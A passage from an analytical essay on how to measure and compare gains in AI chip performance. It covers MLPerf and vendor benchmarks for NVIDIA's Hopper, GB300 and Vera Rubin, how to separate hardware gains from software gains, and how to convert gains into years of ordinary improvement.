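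There are even fewer results for CPUs. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* notes that Intel's Xeons were the host processors in more than half of all v6.0 entries, but that Intel is still the only maker of server processors to submit a CPU-only result. AMD's EPYC, one of the two CPUs in the roofline comparison above, therefore has none. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* (July 2026) covers four NVIDIA platforms and one from AMD, but no CPUs or TPUs, and many of its entries are blank.

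Two results from the same round can still mislead if different companies prepared them. In v6.0, eight B200s in a Dell server slightly outperformed eight B300s from Nebius, a cloud company, on a model that reads images (79 to 78). Dell's entry used the open-source program vLLM, while Nebius used NVIDIA's TensorRT, so differences in software or tuning may have hidden the newer B300's advantage. In a better-matched pair of entries for the same model, both from NVIDIA, four GB300s were 39% faster than four GB200s. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, eight B300s were 20% faster than eight B200s.

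The suites are therefore best for comparing a few generations of GPUs over a year or two. Anyone who wants a longer series, or one that includes CPUs and TPUs, has to rely on specifications or run the tests themselves.

### Separating the chip from its software

A chip often gets faster between benchmark rounds because engineers improve its software. A forecaster can measure that improvement by comparing one chip's results across two rounds, and can measure how much the hardware adds by comparing two chips in the same round. Each comparison has to use the same model, accuracy target and scenario, and results from systems of different sizes have to be divided by the number of chips.

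DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario meets these conditions in MLPerf v5.1 and v6.0. The v5.1 figures come from *AI Inference*, a copy of NVIDIA's results page, and the v6.0 figures come from NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. Both pages list the same accuracy target. The GB200 entries used 72 chips in both rounds, while the GB300 entries used 72 in v5.1 and 288 in v6.0.

| Tokens per second per GPU | v5.1 (September 2025) | v6.0 (April 2026) | Gain between rounds |
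|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4,024 | 6,752 | 1.68 |
| GB300 | 5,842 | 8,661 | 1.48 |
| GB300's lead over GB200 | 1.45 | 1.28 | |

If someone compared the GB200 in v5.1 with the GB300 in v6.0, the newer chip would look 2.15 times as fast. The table shows that hardware contributed a factor of 1.28 to 1.45 and software the remaining 1.48 to 1.68, depending on which round's software is used to compare the chips. Measured in doublings, the new chip accounts for a third to a half of the improvement, and seven months of software work accounts for the rest.

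The 288 GPUs in the later GB300 entry filled four racks, and coordinating them may have slowed them down, in which case 1.48 understates the software gain. That gain also includes the effect of everything else the engineers could change, such as the number format and batch size. MLCommons verifies the total for a system, not the total divided by the number of chips, so CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, labels its own per-GPU figures from MLPerf Endpoints "unverified".

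The software gain also depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's best offline result per GPU in v5.1 was 224 tokens a second, which Wccftech attributes to the GB300. In v6.0 the GB300 reached 271 tokens a second, only 1.21 times as fast. Engineers had already tuned their systems for Llama 3.1 405B in the round before v5.1, while DeepSeek-R1 was new in v5.1, so they probably had fewer easy improvements left to make on Llama.

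The gains can be much larger when users need fast responses. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that updates to one of its software libraries made the GB200 up to five times faster on low-latency work in four months. With only a few requests in progress, a GPU can spend much of its time starting and coordinating many small programs. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the eight GPUs in a B200 server have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 trillion bytes a second, and the model GLM-5 needs to read about 21 billion bytes per token at 4 bits. Memory bandwidth alone would allow about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user, but GPUs fall far short of that in practice. Better software can recover some of the lost time. For example, NVIDIA's update lets the GPU prepare one program before the previous one has finished.

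A new chip's lead at launch can therefore change as software improves. If the older chip already has mature software and little room to improve, the lead will grow. But the GB300's lead over the GB200 shrank from 45% to 28%, because the older chip gained more from software over the same period.

### From Hopper to the GB300

The table lists published figures for the gain from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to the GB300. The baseline is the H200 in every row except "up to 50", where NVIDIA says only "Hopper". The Epoch AI figure is from *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

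| Measure | Gain | Unit | Workload | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | 2.5 | per GPU | none | NVIDIA's specifications |
| Peak in each chip's shortest format | 7.5 | per GPU | none | NVIDIA's specifications |
| Epoch AI's index | 8 | per GPU | simulated agents, 262,000 cached tokens | *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* |
| AgentX | up to 15 | per megawatt | coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | NVIDIA |
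| AgentPerf | 24 | per megawatt, GPUs only | coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | NVIDIA |
| InferenceX | up to 40 | per megawatt | DeepSeek-R1, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | NVIDIA |
| AgentPerf | 41 | per GPU | coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | NVIDIA |
| InferenceX | up to 50 | per megawatt | low-latency work | IT-Online |
| AgentX | about 80 | per megawatt | coding agents on Kimi K3 | NVIDIA |

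The benchmark figures all come from NVIDIA's accounts of other organisations' tests. They are probably accurate, but NVIDIA chose which ones to publicise.

**Peak speed and Epoch AI's index.** At 8 bits, the GB300's peak speed is about 5,000 trillion operations a second, roughly 2.5 times the H200's 2,000 trillion. Measured gains can be close to this ratio on simple work. In Wccftech's chart of v5.1 results for Llama 2 70B, eight B200s were 2.1 times as fast as eight H200s, though Wccftech places these results in the open division, so the entrants may have altered the model. If the GB300 can use 4 bits, the ratio of peak speeds triples to 7.5, because the H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's index, which also counts memory and links between chips, gives a similar figure of 8 for agents with very long contexts.

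In AgentPerf, the GB300 served 57.5 agents per GPU at 30 tokens a second each, and the H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold gain. Memory helps to explain why the gain is so far above 2.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up 800 gigabytes if all were stored at 4 bits. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 41 gigabytes per GPU for the agents' cached text. A GB300 rack has about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves up to 277 gigabytes per GPU. The space for agents therefore grows almost sevenfold, although memory per GPU only doubles. The extra space also allows larger batches, which raise throughput.

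The GB300's gain over the H200 is 41x per GPU but 24x per megawatt, because the GB300 uses more power. Dividing the published results per megawatt by those per GPU shows that each GB300 drew about 940 watts during the test and each H200 about 540. NVIDIA's headline figure for the test is lower, at "up to 20x". The power figures cover only the GPUs and their memory.

The software tuning also favoured the GB300. NVIDIA submitted the settings for the GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis prepared those for the H200. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) says the H200 may have more room for improvement as a result. If NVIDIA's engineers doubled the H200's score, for example, the gain per megawatt would fall to 12-fold.

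AgentX and AgentPerf both tested coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is reassuring that their gains per megawatt, 15 and 24, are fairly close. But they use different recorded sessions, compare different speeds and count power differently. AgentX uses provisioned power, which is the amount an operator sets aside for the system, rather than the power the GPUs draw.

The much higher gain on Kimi K3 probably comes from the model's size. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which is more than the eight H200s in a server can hold, so the model must be split across at least two servers. Connections between servers are slower than those within one. In the GB300 rack, all 72 GPUs share a fast network, and the model takes up only a small part of their memory. An H200 server is therefore a poor baseline for this model, and a gain of 80 is weak evidence of the progress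 users of smaller models would see.

**Fixed-length tests and low latency.** The gains of "up to" 40 and 50 times describe the speed per user at which the gap between the two systems is widest. As the required speed rises, the H200 can serve fewer users, until it can't reach the speed at all. Just before that point, the ratio can be extremely high even if the GB300 is also serving few users. Beyond it, no ratio can be calculated. For the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis gives the GB300's throughput as 16,586 tokens a second per chip at 135 tokens a second per user, and 4,925 at 240, but has no H200 result at either speed.

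A fixed-length test is still useful because it doesn't reuse earlier text. SemiAnalysis considers it the cleaner test of the chips and their low-level software. AgentX also depends on how well a system stores cached text, moves it between machines and sends each request to the right machine. The gains of 40 and 15 come from different models as well as different tests, so the published figures can't show how much of the difference is due to agents.

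The most useful figure depends on the buyer. An operator that has H200s and a fixed power supply, and wants to run coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, could reasonably expect about a 15- to 24-fold gain. For short documents processed overnight, the B200's 2.1-fold gain is a better guide. For a company that could already buy GB200s, the appropriate baseline is the GB200. Even for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, NVIDIA puts the GB300's advantage over the GB200 in cost per token at no more than 1.5-fold.

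### From the GB300 to Vera Rubin

Estimates of the gain from NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, vary similarly. Using its model, Epoch AI estimates a gain of about 2.2 times per chip from the GB300 to the VR200, the platform's GPU. This is much smaller than the previous eightfold step, and Epoch AI expects growth in the world's capacity to run agents to slow. NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 3.3 times the GB300's dense peak. It also reports gains of more than tenfold per kilowatt on MLPerf Endpoints and up to 30-fold per megawatt on AgentX. NVIDIA measured the Rubin systems itself in both tests, and both results were still awaiting review when it published them.

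NVIDIA's MLPerf comparison of the two systems used Kimi K3 with a minimum speed of 50 tokens a second per user, which helps to explain the difference.

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 100.9 |

Vera Rubin's throughput is 11 times the GB300's per kilowatt and 28 times per GPU. The GB300 handled only one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin handled 32. The required speed is close to the GB300's limit, so its throughput is very low, as Hopper's was in the low-latency comparisons.

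The way MLCommons draws its curves may exaggerate the gap. It credits a system only for the points its owner has measured and doesn't estimate performance between them, because the system might run out of memory or slow down sharply between those points. The GB300 was running at 56.2 tokens a second per user, so it could probably have served more requests before falling to 50. If it could have served twice as many with twice the throughput and the same power, the gain per kilowatt would have been 5.6 instead of 11. Across the three models NVIDIA tested, its gains per kilowatt ranged from 5 to 10.

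The choice of figures matters even more when a forecaster combines the two steps. Epoch AI's gains of 8 and 2.2, which use the same simulated workload, multiply to about 18 from the H200 to the VR200. The AgentX gains on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 15 and 30, multiply to 450. But the gain of 30 applies at 160 tokens a second per user, and NVIDIA doesn't give the speed for the gain of 15. Unless both gains apply at the same speed, no user would see a gain of 450. To measure the combined gain, someone would have to run all three chips at the same speed per user, one that the H200 can reach.

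## How a gain converts into years of ordinary improvement

To convert a measured gain into years, a forecaster also needs the rate at which the baseline's class of hardware normally improves. Published rates range from 3% to more than 60% a year, so a tenfold gain can equal anywhere from less than five years of progress to 78.

### The formula

Suppose the baseline improves by a fraction *r* each year, where *r* is 0.5 for 50%. After one year its performance is (1 + *r*) times today's, and after *t* years it is (1 + *r*)^*t* times today's. The baseline matches the new chip when this factor equals the gain, *G*:

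(1 + *r*)^*t* = *G*

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *t* gives the number of years:

years = ln(*G*) / ln(1 + *r*)

The doubling time is the same expression with a gain of 2, so an equivalent formula is:

years = doubling time × log₂(*G*)

Here log₂(*G*) is the number of doublings in the gain. A tenfold gain is 3.32 doublings, or 6.6 years if each doubling takes two years.

The number of years grows much more slowly than the gain because it depends on the gain's logarithm. With a two-year doubling time, a gain of 20 equals 8.6 years and a gain of 100 equals 13.3. Doubling the gain always adds exactly one doubling time. When gains multiply, their years add. For example, Epoch AI's modelled gains of 8 from the H200 to the GB300 and 2.2 from the GB300 to the VR200 equal 3 and 1.1 doublings, or 4.1 in total.

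The formula also gives a quick way to check published figures, and several are inconsistent with it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's largest TPU systems became 3,600 times faster between 2017 and 2025, and gives the growth rate as nearly 100% a year. Eight years of growth at 100% would make them only 256 times faster. The correct rate is about 178% a year, and much of that growth comes from linking 36 times as many chips.

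Epoch AI reports that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year would double it in 2.1 years. A tenfold gain equals 6.8 years of improvement at the 40% rate, or 9.0 years at the 2.7-year doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) equates average speedups of 5 to 18 times from shorter number formats with "3-9 years" of improvement at a 2.3-year doubling time, but that doubling time gives 5.3 to 9.6 years.

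### Measured rates

Researchers usually estimate a rate by plotting the natural logarithm of each chip's performance against its release date and fitting a straight line. If the line's slope is *β* per year, the yearly rate is e^*β* − 1 and the doubling time is ln(2)/*β* years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by researchers at MIT, applies this method to 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025.

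Most of the other rates come from Epoch AI. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) uses a database of more than 170 accelerators from several companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate with an uncertainty range. The rate for 16-bit energy efficiency is from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). For operations per dollar, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs and cites a long-run CPU trend from AI Impacts.

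The TPU rates below compare the first and last chips that Jouppi and colleagues list. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, except those for the 470 GPUs, which are 95% intervals.

| Measure | Yearly rate | Doubling time (years) | Sample | Tenfold gain (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU single-thread speed, at its fastest | 52% | 1.7 | Hennessy and Patterson, 1980s | 5.5 |
| CPU single-thread speed, recent | 3% | 23 | Hennessy and Patterson, 2018 | 78 |
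| CPU operations per dollar | 35% | 2.3 | AI Impacts, since 1940 | 7.7 |
| Accelerator speed, 16-bit | 36–38% (28–48%) | 2.2–2.3 | Rahman; *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 7.1–7.5 (5.9–9.3) |
| NVIDIA GPU speed, 16-bit | 62% | 1.43 | 102 data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 4.8 |
| Google TPU speed, 16-bit | 63% | 1.4 | TPU v2 to v7, 2017–2025 | 4.7 |
| Accelerator operations per watt, 16-bit | 40% | 2.1 | Epoch AI, leading chips to 2024 | 6.8 |
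| Accelerator operations per watt, 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | Epoch AI, 43 chips, 2010–2023 | 10 (9–11) |
| GPU operations per dollar, 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 (7.5–9.0) |
| Total Processing Performance per dollar | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | Epoch AI, 24 chips bought 2023–2025 | 5.8 (4.5–7.5) |
| Accelerator memory bandwidth | 18% | 4.1 (3–5) | Epoch AI, 47 chips, 2010–2023 | 14 (11–17) |
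| NVIDIA GPU memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 102 data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 11 |
| Google TPU memory bandwidth | 34% | 2.4 | TPU v2 to v7, 2017–2025 | 7.9 |

A tenfold gain equals 5.5 years of improvement at the CPU's best rate and 78 years at its 2018 rate. At 37% a year, the middle of the estimates for 16-bit accelerator speed, it equals 7.3 years.

### Why the rates differ

The two rates for 16-bit speed, 36% for accelerators in general and 62% for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, are far apart for what looks like the same measure. The MIT researchers give two reasons. First, Epoch AI's broader database gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use for AI. Second, Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary circuits and to Tensor Cores, while the MIT researchers use whichever is faster on each GPU. Their trend therefore includes the jump in 2017, when NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores. It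 also includes a move from 32 bits to 16, because NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speed for those earlier GPUs.

The 62% rate better describes how quickly buyers of NVIDIA's GPUs have gained speed, whatever the cause. A forecaster holding the type of circuit and the number format constant needs a lower rate. Epoch AI estimates growth in raw operations at around 20% a year before counting Tensor Cores and shorter number formats. At that rate, a tenfold gain would equal 12.6 years of improvement.

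Some rates are much higher because they compare speeds in different number formats. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is a loose term for the rapid improvement of GPUs. In a 2024 version, NVIDIA compared the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations, which also assume a sparse model. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* criticises this version. It gives a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would equal only 2.7 years of improvement. Google's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. The peak speed of its TPUs rose 100-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 78% a year, if one compares 16-bit operations on the first chip with 8-bit operations on the last. Using 16-bit operations for both, it rose 50-fold, or 63% a year.

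Part of the annual gain in speed per chip also comes from chips becoming more expensive and using more power. NVIDIA's release prices rose by about 15% a year, so a 62% annual gain in speed per chip is a 41% gain per dollar (1.62 divided by 1.15). Between 2017 and 2025, the 16-bit speed of Google's TPU systems rose 50-fold per chip, while their rated power per chip rose about 3.4-fold. Speed per watt therefore rose about 15-fold, or 40% a year, which matches Epoch AI's rate for the energy efficiency of leading accelerators.

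The ordinary rate of improvement depends on the period measured, because new generations of chips arrive in steps. In Epoch AI's data on chip purchases, performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The 49% rate averages the two. Google's peak performance per watt grew by about 3% a year from the TPU v4 of 2021 to the v5p of 2023, and by about 137% a year from the v5p to the TPU v7 of 2025, which added faster 8-bit arithmetic. A tenfold gain equals nearly 80 years of improvement at the first of Google's rates, but less than three at the second. A forecaster should therefore measure the ordinary rate over several generations of chips.

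Comparing two chips can mislead even over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, the H100 of 2022 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is growth of 60% a year. But in the same overview, the trend in performance per dollar is a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. Part of the gap probably arises because both chips are flagships and only the H100 has Tensor Cores.

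Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed on NVIDIA's GPUs, on Google's TPUs and on accelerators in general. Decode speed on small batches depends mainly on bandwidth, so the bandwidth rate is usually the right one for converting a gain in it into years. A tenfold gain equals about 8 to 14 years of improvement at the bandwidth rates, compared with 5 to 7.5 years at the rates for 16-bit arithmetic.

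### The baseline affects both the gain and the rate

Changing the baseline changes both the gain and the ordinary rate of improvement. The hypothetical accelerator ran a 70-billion-weight model twice as fast as a GPU and up to 90 times as fast as a CPU. The table converts both gains into years at 30% a year, a CPU rate implied by CSET's 26-year claim, and at NVIDIA's 62%.

| Gain | Years at the CPU rate (30%) | Years at the GPU rate (62%) |
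|---|---|---|
| 90 times a CPU | 17 | 9.3 |
| Twice a GPU | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The 17-year and 1.4-year figures are both valid. CPUs would need 17 years to match the accelerator if they kept improving at 30% a year, and GPUs would need 1.4 years at their own rate. The other two figures combine a gain over one class with the rate of another, so they do not describe the progress of any real processor. This mistake is easy to make with the best-known data, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, because it leaves out CPUs. Its rates should not be used to convert a gain over a CPU into years.

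The gain and the annual rate must also use the same metric. Google's first TPU had 83 times the CPU's performance per watt, excluding the host server. Single-thread speed has recently improved by 3% a year, and at that rate an 83-fold gain would take 149 years. That result is meaningless because single-thread speed does not measure efficiency.

Another mistake is to use growth in the world's total computing capacity as the rate at which a single chip improves. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) measures the combined capacity of all AI chips sold to date, which grows when people buy more chips as well as better ones. At 4.6 times a year, the GB300's modelled eightfold gain over the H200 would equal only 1.4 years of improvement. The growth rate of 2.5 times a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has the same problem, because it covers the total computing power of the chips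 sold each quarter.

A gain over a CPU can also increase every year without any unusual progress. If GPUs improve by 62% a year and CPUs by 30%, the GPU's lead grows by about 25% a year, which is equivalent to 0.84 years of CPU progress. After a decade, a GPU that had only kept to its own trend would have extended its lead by more than eight years of CPU progress. A forecaster who saw only the CPU comparison might mistake this for an acceleration.

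### Google's seven years

In 2016, Google described the TPU's tenfold gain in performance per watt as about seven years of progress, or three generations of Moore's law. The arithmetic is roughly right. A tenfold gain in seven years means doubling every 2.1 years, or improving 39% a year. Three doublings give only an eightfold gain, so Google was evidently rounding.

The choice of rate is more doubtful, because Moore's law concerns transistor counts and Google's gain was in performance per watt. CIO's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit said to advance Moore's Law* quotes a speech from the same day in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the TPU with all commercially available GPUs and FPGAs (chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture). A suitable rate of ordinary improvement for this baseline is therefore the growth in GPUs' performance per watt.

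At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year for leading accelerators, a tenfold gain is worth 6.8 years, almost exactly Google's figure. However, that rate includes chips released up to 2024, many of them with Tensor Cores. The rate for 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every three years, is probably closer to what GPU makers had achieved by 2016. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth 10 years, so Google's figure was reasonable and perhaps a little low.

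### CSET's 26 years

CSET equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency over CPUs with 26 years of CPU improvement. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, so this implies that CPUs double in efficiency every 2.6 years, or improve by 30% a year. At the two-year doubling usually associated with Moore's law, the same gain would take 20 years. It would take 23 years at AI Impacts' trend for CPU operations per dollar, and 16 or 234 years at the two single-thread rates.

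The single-thread rates are a poor match for a claim about efficiency, and without them the range is 20 to 26 years. CSET's figure is at the slow end of that range, which makes sense for a period when Moore's law was slowing.

The 26-year figure means that the AI chip leads today's CPU by as much as today's CPU would lead one from 26 years earlier, if CPUs had improved by 30% a year. It is not a forecast of when CPUs will catch up. CSET expects Moore's law to keep slowing, and if CPUs improved by 15% a year from now on, they would need 49 years to match today's AI chip.

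The thousandfold gain is also near the upper end of CSET's range, which describes AI chips as tens or even thousands of times more efficient than CPUs. At 30% a year, a tenfold gain equals about 9 years of improvement and a hundredfold gain about 18. Someone who cites 26 years for AI chips in general is therefore assuming an unusually large gain.

### Converting the TPU and GB300 gains

The same method converts the gains over the first TPU's baselines and over NVIDIA's Hopper generation into years. Each row uses the available improvement rate that most closely matches the baseline's hardware class and the measure.

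| Comparison | Gain | Ordinary rate | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU over K80 GPU, speed per die | 15 | 35% | 9 |
| First TPU over K80 GPU, per watt including host | 16 | 26% | 12 |
| First TPU over CPU, per watt including host | 34 | 30% | 13 |
| The same, if the CPU ran 8-bit software | about 10 | 30% | 9 |
| GB300 over H200, peak 8-bit speed per GPU | 2.5 | 62% | 1.9 |
| GB300 over H100, Total Processing Performance per dollar | 2.33 | 49% | 2.1 |
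| GB300 over H200, coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro per megawatt | 15–24 | 40% | 8–9 |
| GB300 over H200, coding agents on Kimi K3 per megawatt | 80 | 40% | 13 |
| GB300 over Hopper, tokens per dollar | up to 35 | 49% | up to 9 |

The first TPU's gains convert to a fairly narrow range of 9 to 13 years. The higher gain over the CPU makes less difference than one might expect, partly because the number of years grows with the logarithm of the gain.

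Converting a gain into years of ordinary progress can poorly predict how long a competitor will need to catch up. The TPU's 15-fold speed advantage over the K80 equalled nine years of ordinary GPU progress, but NVIDIA's P40 closed much of that gap within about two years, partly by adding 8-bit arithmetic.

The first two GB300 rows are the most reliable conversions, because the gain and the rate both come from specifications. They put the GB300 about two years ahead of its predecessors. The last three rows give much higher figures, but they convert gains in delivered tokens using rates for peak performance. Tokens per megawatt can also rise through better software, more memory and faster links between chips. If these improvements are routine, the ordinary rate for delivered tokens is higher than 40%, and the gains are worth fewer years than the table shows.

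At 49% a year, the GB300's gain per dollar equals 2.1 years of ordinary improvement when measured by specifications and up to 9 years when measured by the cost of a token. According to IT-Online, the largest cost reductions occur on low-latency work, so 9 years is an upper limit for a favourable workload.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index raises a similar problem because it has no established long-run growth rate. The GB300's eightfold gain would equal 4.3 years of ordinary improvement if the index normally grew as fast as NVIDIA's 16-bit speed, and 10 years if it grew only as fast as memory bandwidth. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports two steps in the index, one of 3 doublings and one of 1.1, which are too few and too different to establish a rate.

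### When a gain counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts records an advance if its jump exceeds ten years of earlier progress, after subtracting the time since the previous record. For an exponential trend, the discontinuity in years is:

discontinuity = ln(*G*) / ln(1 + *r*) − years since the previous record

Measuring in years lets AI Impacts compare advances in very different technologies. A twofold improvement is ordinary for computer chips but would be extraordinary for the speed of passenger ships, so it would count as many more years of progress for ships than for chips.

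The shape of the earlier trend can matter as much as its speed. Suppose a chip's performance was 50 units two years ago, is 100 now, and jumps to 1,000. If the earlier trend was exponential, performance doubled every two years, and the jump equals 6.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the trend was linear, performance rose by 25 units a year, and the jump equals 36 years. AI Impacts' example of a record that rises by two units a year uses a linear trend, but an exponential trend fits the history of computer hardware much better.

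By this test, Google's first TPU is a borderline case. NVIDIA had announced the K80 about six months before Google deployed the TPU. The TPU's 16-fold gain per watt, which counts the host server's power, equals 12 years of progress at the 32-bit rate. Subtracting the six months leaves a discontinuity of about 11.5 years, just over the threshold. At Epoch AI's 40% rate, the discontinuity would be 7.7 years, below the threshold. The slower rate seems more appropriate because AI Impacts bases its test on the rate of progress before the advance. Epoch AI also cites a 2019 analysis of more than 4,000 GPUs in which operations per watt doubled only every three to four years.

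But the K80 was probably not Google's best baseline. Against a CPU running 8-bit software, the gain of about 10 times equals 9 years of ordinary improvement, which is below the threshold even before subtracting the time since the CPU's release. The TPU was a large advance by either comparison, but whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on choices on which reasonable people could differ.

The GB300 is on or below trend by its specifications. Its peak 8-bit speed is 2.5 times that of the H100 and H200, which have the same peak speed. The H100 came out in 2022 and the GB300 in 2025, so a gain that would take 1.9 years at the trend rate took about three. The discontinuity is therefore about minus one year.

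Including the new chip in the trend can make a real jump look like fewer years of progress than it was. Epoch AI's 49% rate for performance per dollar comes partly from purchases of the GB300. The earlier 6% rate excludes those purchases, but it is low because buyers mostly bought the same generation of chips throughout that period, and it would convert the GB300's 2.33-fold gain into 14.5 years. A trend over several generations that ends just before the new chip avoids both problems.

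### How errors carry into the years

Any percentage error in the doubling time produces the same percentage error in the number of years, whatever the gain, so the absolute error grows with the gain. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% per year has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over that interval, a tenfold gain represents 4.5 to 7.5 years of ordinary improvement, and a thousandfold gain represents 14 to 22 years.

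Researchers who have the slope of the fitted line and its standard error, σ, can estimate the standard error of the years directly:

standard error of the years ≈ ln(*G*) × σ / *β*²

This is a general version of the formula that *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* uses for doubling times. It approximates a curved relationship with a straight line, which works well when σ is small compared with *β*. For the 38% rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, it gives a 90% range of about 5.5 to 8.8 years for a tenfold gain. Converting each end of the rate's interval separately gives a more accurate range of 5.9 to 9.3 years.

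These intervals cover only the scatter of chips around one trend, not the choice of sample, which can matter more. The 62% rate for NVIDIA's 16-bit speed is well above the 28% to 48% interval for accelerators in general. A forecaster who is unsure which group is the right baseline should therefore convert the gain with both rates.

Converting a gain into years is especially sensitive to small errors when the annual rate of improvement is low. If the rate is 52%, an error of one percentage point changes the result for a tenfold gain by about a month. With a 3% rate, the same error could put the result as low as 59 years or as high as 116. Precise figures based on recent single-thread CPU progress are therefore unreliable, even when the unit is right.

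Errors in the gain usually matter less than errors in the rate. If a benchmark overstates a gain by a factor of two, that adds one doubling time to the result, which is 1.4 years at NVIDIA's rate for 16-bit speed. Google's TPU study can support a gain over the CPU of 5 to 83 times. At 30% improvement a year, those gains equal 6 and 17 years, so a 17-fold range in the gain produces less than a threefold range in years. Switching between the two single-thread CPU rates changes the number of years by a factor of 14, whatever the gain.

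## Which hardware gains can be repeated

Converting a gain into years treats it as part of a trend, but some gains can happen only once. A company that moves its models from CPUs to GPUs may run them 13 times faster. It cannot repeat that switch, so its later progress depends on how quickly GPUs improve.

### Splicing and chaining a series

Suppose a forecaster has these invented speeds, in tokens per second, for one model on three classes of chip.

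| Year | CPU | GPU | ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | | |
| 2015 | 20 | 200 | |
| 2018 | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2021 | 80 | 800 | 4,000 |

Each class of chip doubles in speed every three years, or 26% a year. If a forecaster combines the fastest chips of 2012, 2015 and 2018 into one trend, speed rises from 10 to 200 to 2,000 tokens a second, which is growth of 142% a year. Extending that trend gives about 28,000 tokens a second for 2021, but the ASIC reaches only 4,000. The forecast is seven times too high because the forecaster has assumed that new classes of chip will keep arriving.

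The forecaster can instead chain the series by measuring growth within one class at a time and switching class only in a year when both classes have run the same model. The series doubles on CPUs between 2012 and 2015, on GPUs between 2015 and 2018, and on ASICs between 2018 and 2021, so it grows eightfold in nine years. The forecaster records the switch to GPUs in 2015 as a separate tenfold gain and the switch to ASICs in 2018 as a separate fivefold gain. The full gain from the first CPU to the last ASIC is 400-fold (8 × 10 × 5), but only the eightfold part is evidence of a continuing rate.

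If one class of hardware is improving faster than the other, the gain from switching between them depends on the year of the switch. The best year to link the two is usually the first year buyers could have switched.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) chained real data in a similar way in *The accelerator wall*. They had frame rates for 24 video games, but no single game had run on every generation of GPU. If two generations shared at least five games, Fuchs and Wentzlaff averaged the speed ratios for those games. Otherwise they linked the two through other generations that shared games with both.

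### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

A chained series shows how fast one class of chip has improved, but not whether that rate can continue, which depends on where the improvement came from. The best-known breakdown for GPUs is in Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, plotted the peak inference speed of the company's chips over about ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He attributed the roughly thousandfold gain to four sources.

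| Source | Factor | Doublings | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 10% |
| All four | 1,000 | 10.0 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total gain is its share of the doublings. Ten doublings in ten years is growth of 100% a year, while the manufacturing process alone would have given about 10% a year.

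The H100 performs 4,000 trillion operations per second on sparse models but only 2,000 trillion on ordinary, dense ones, so the gain for an ordinary model is about 500-fold.

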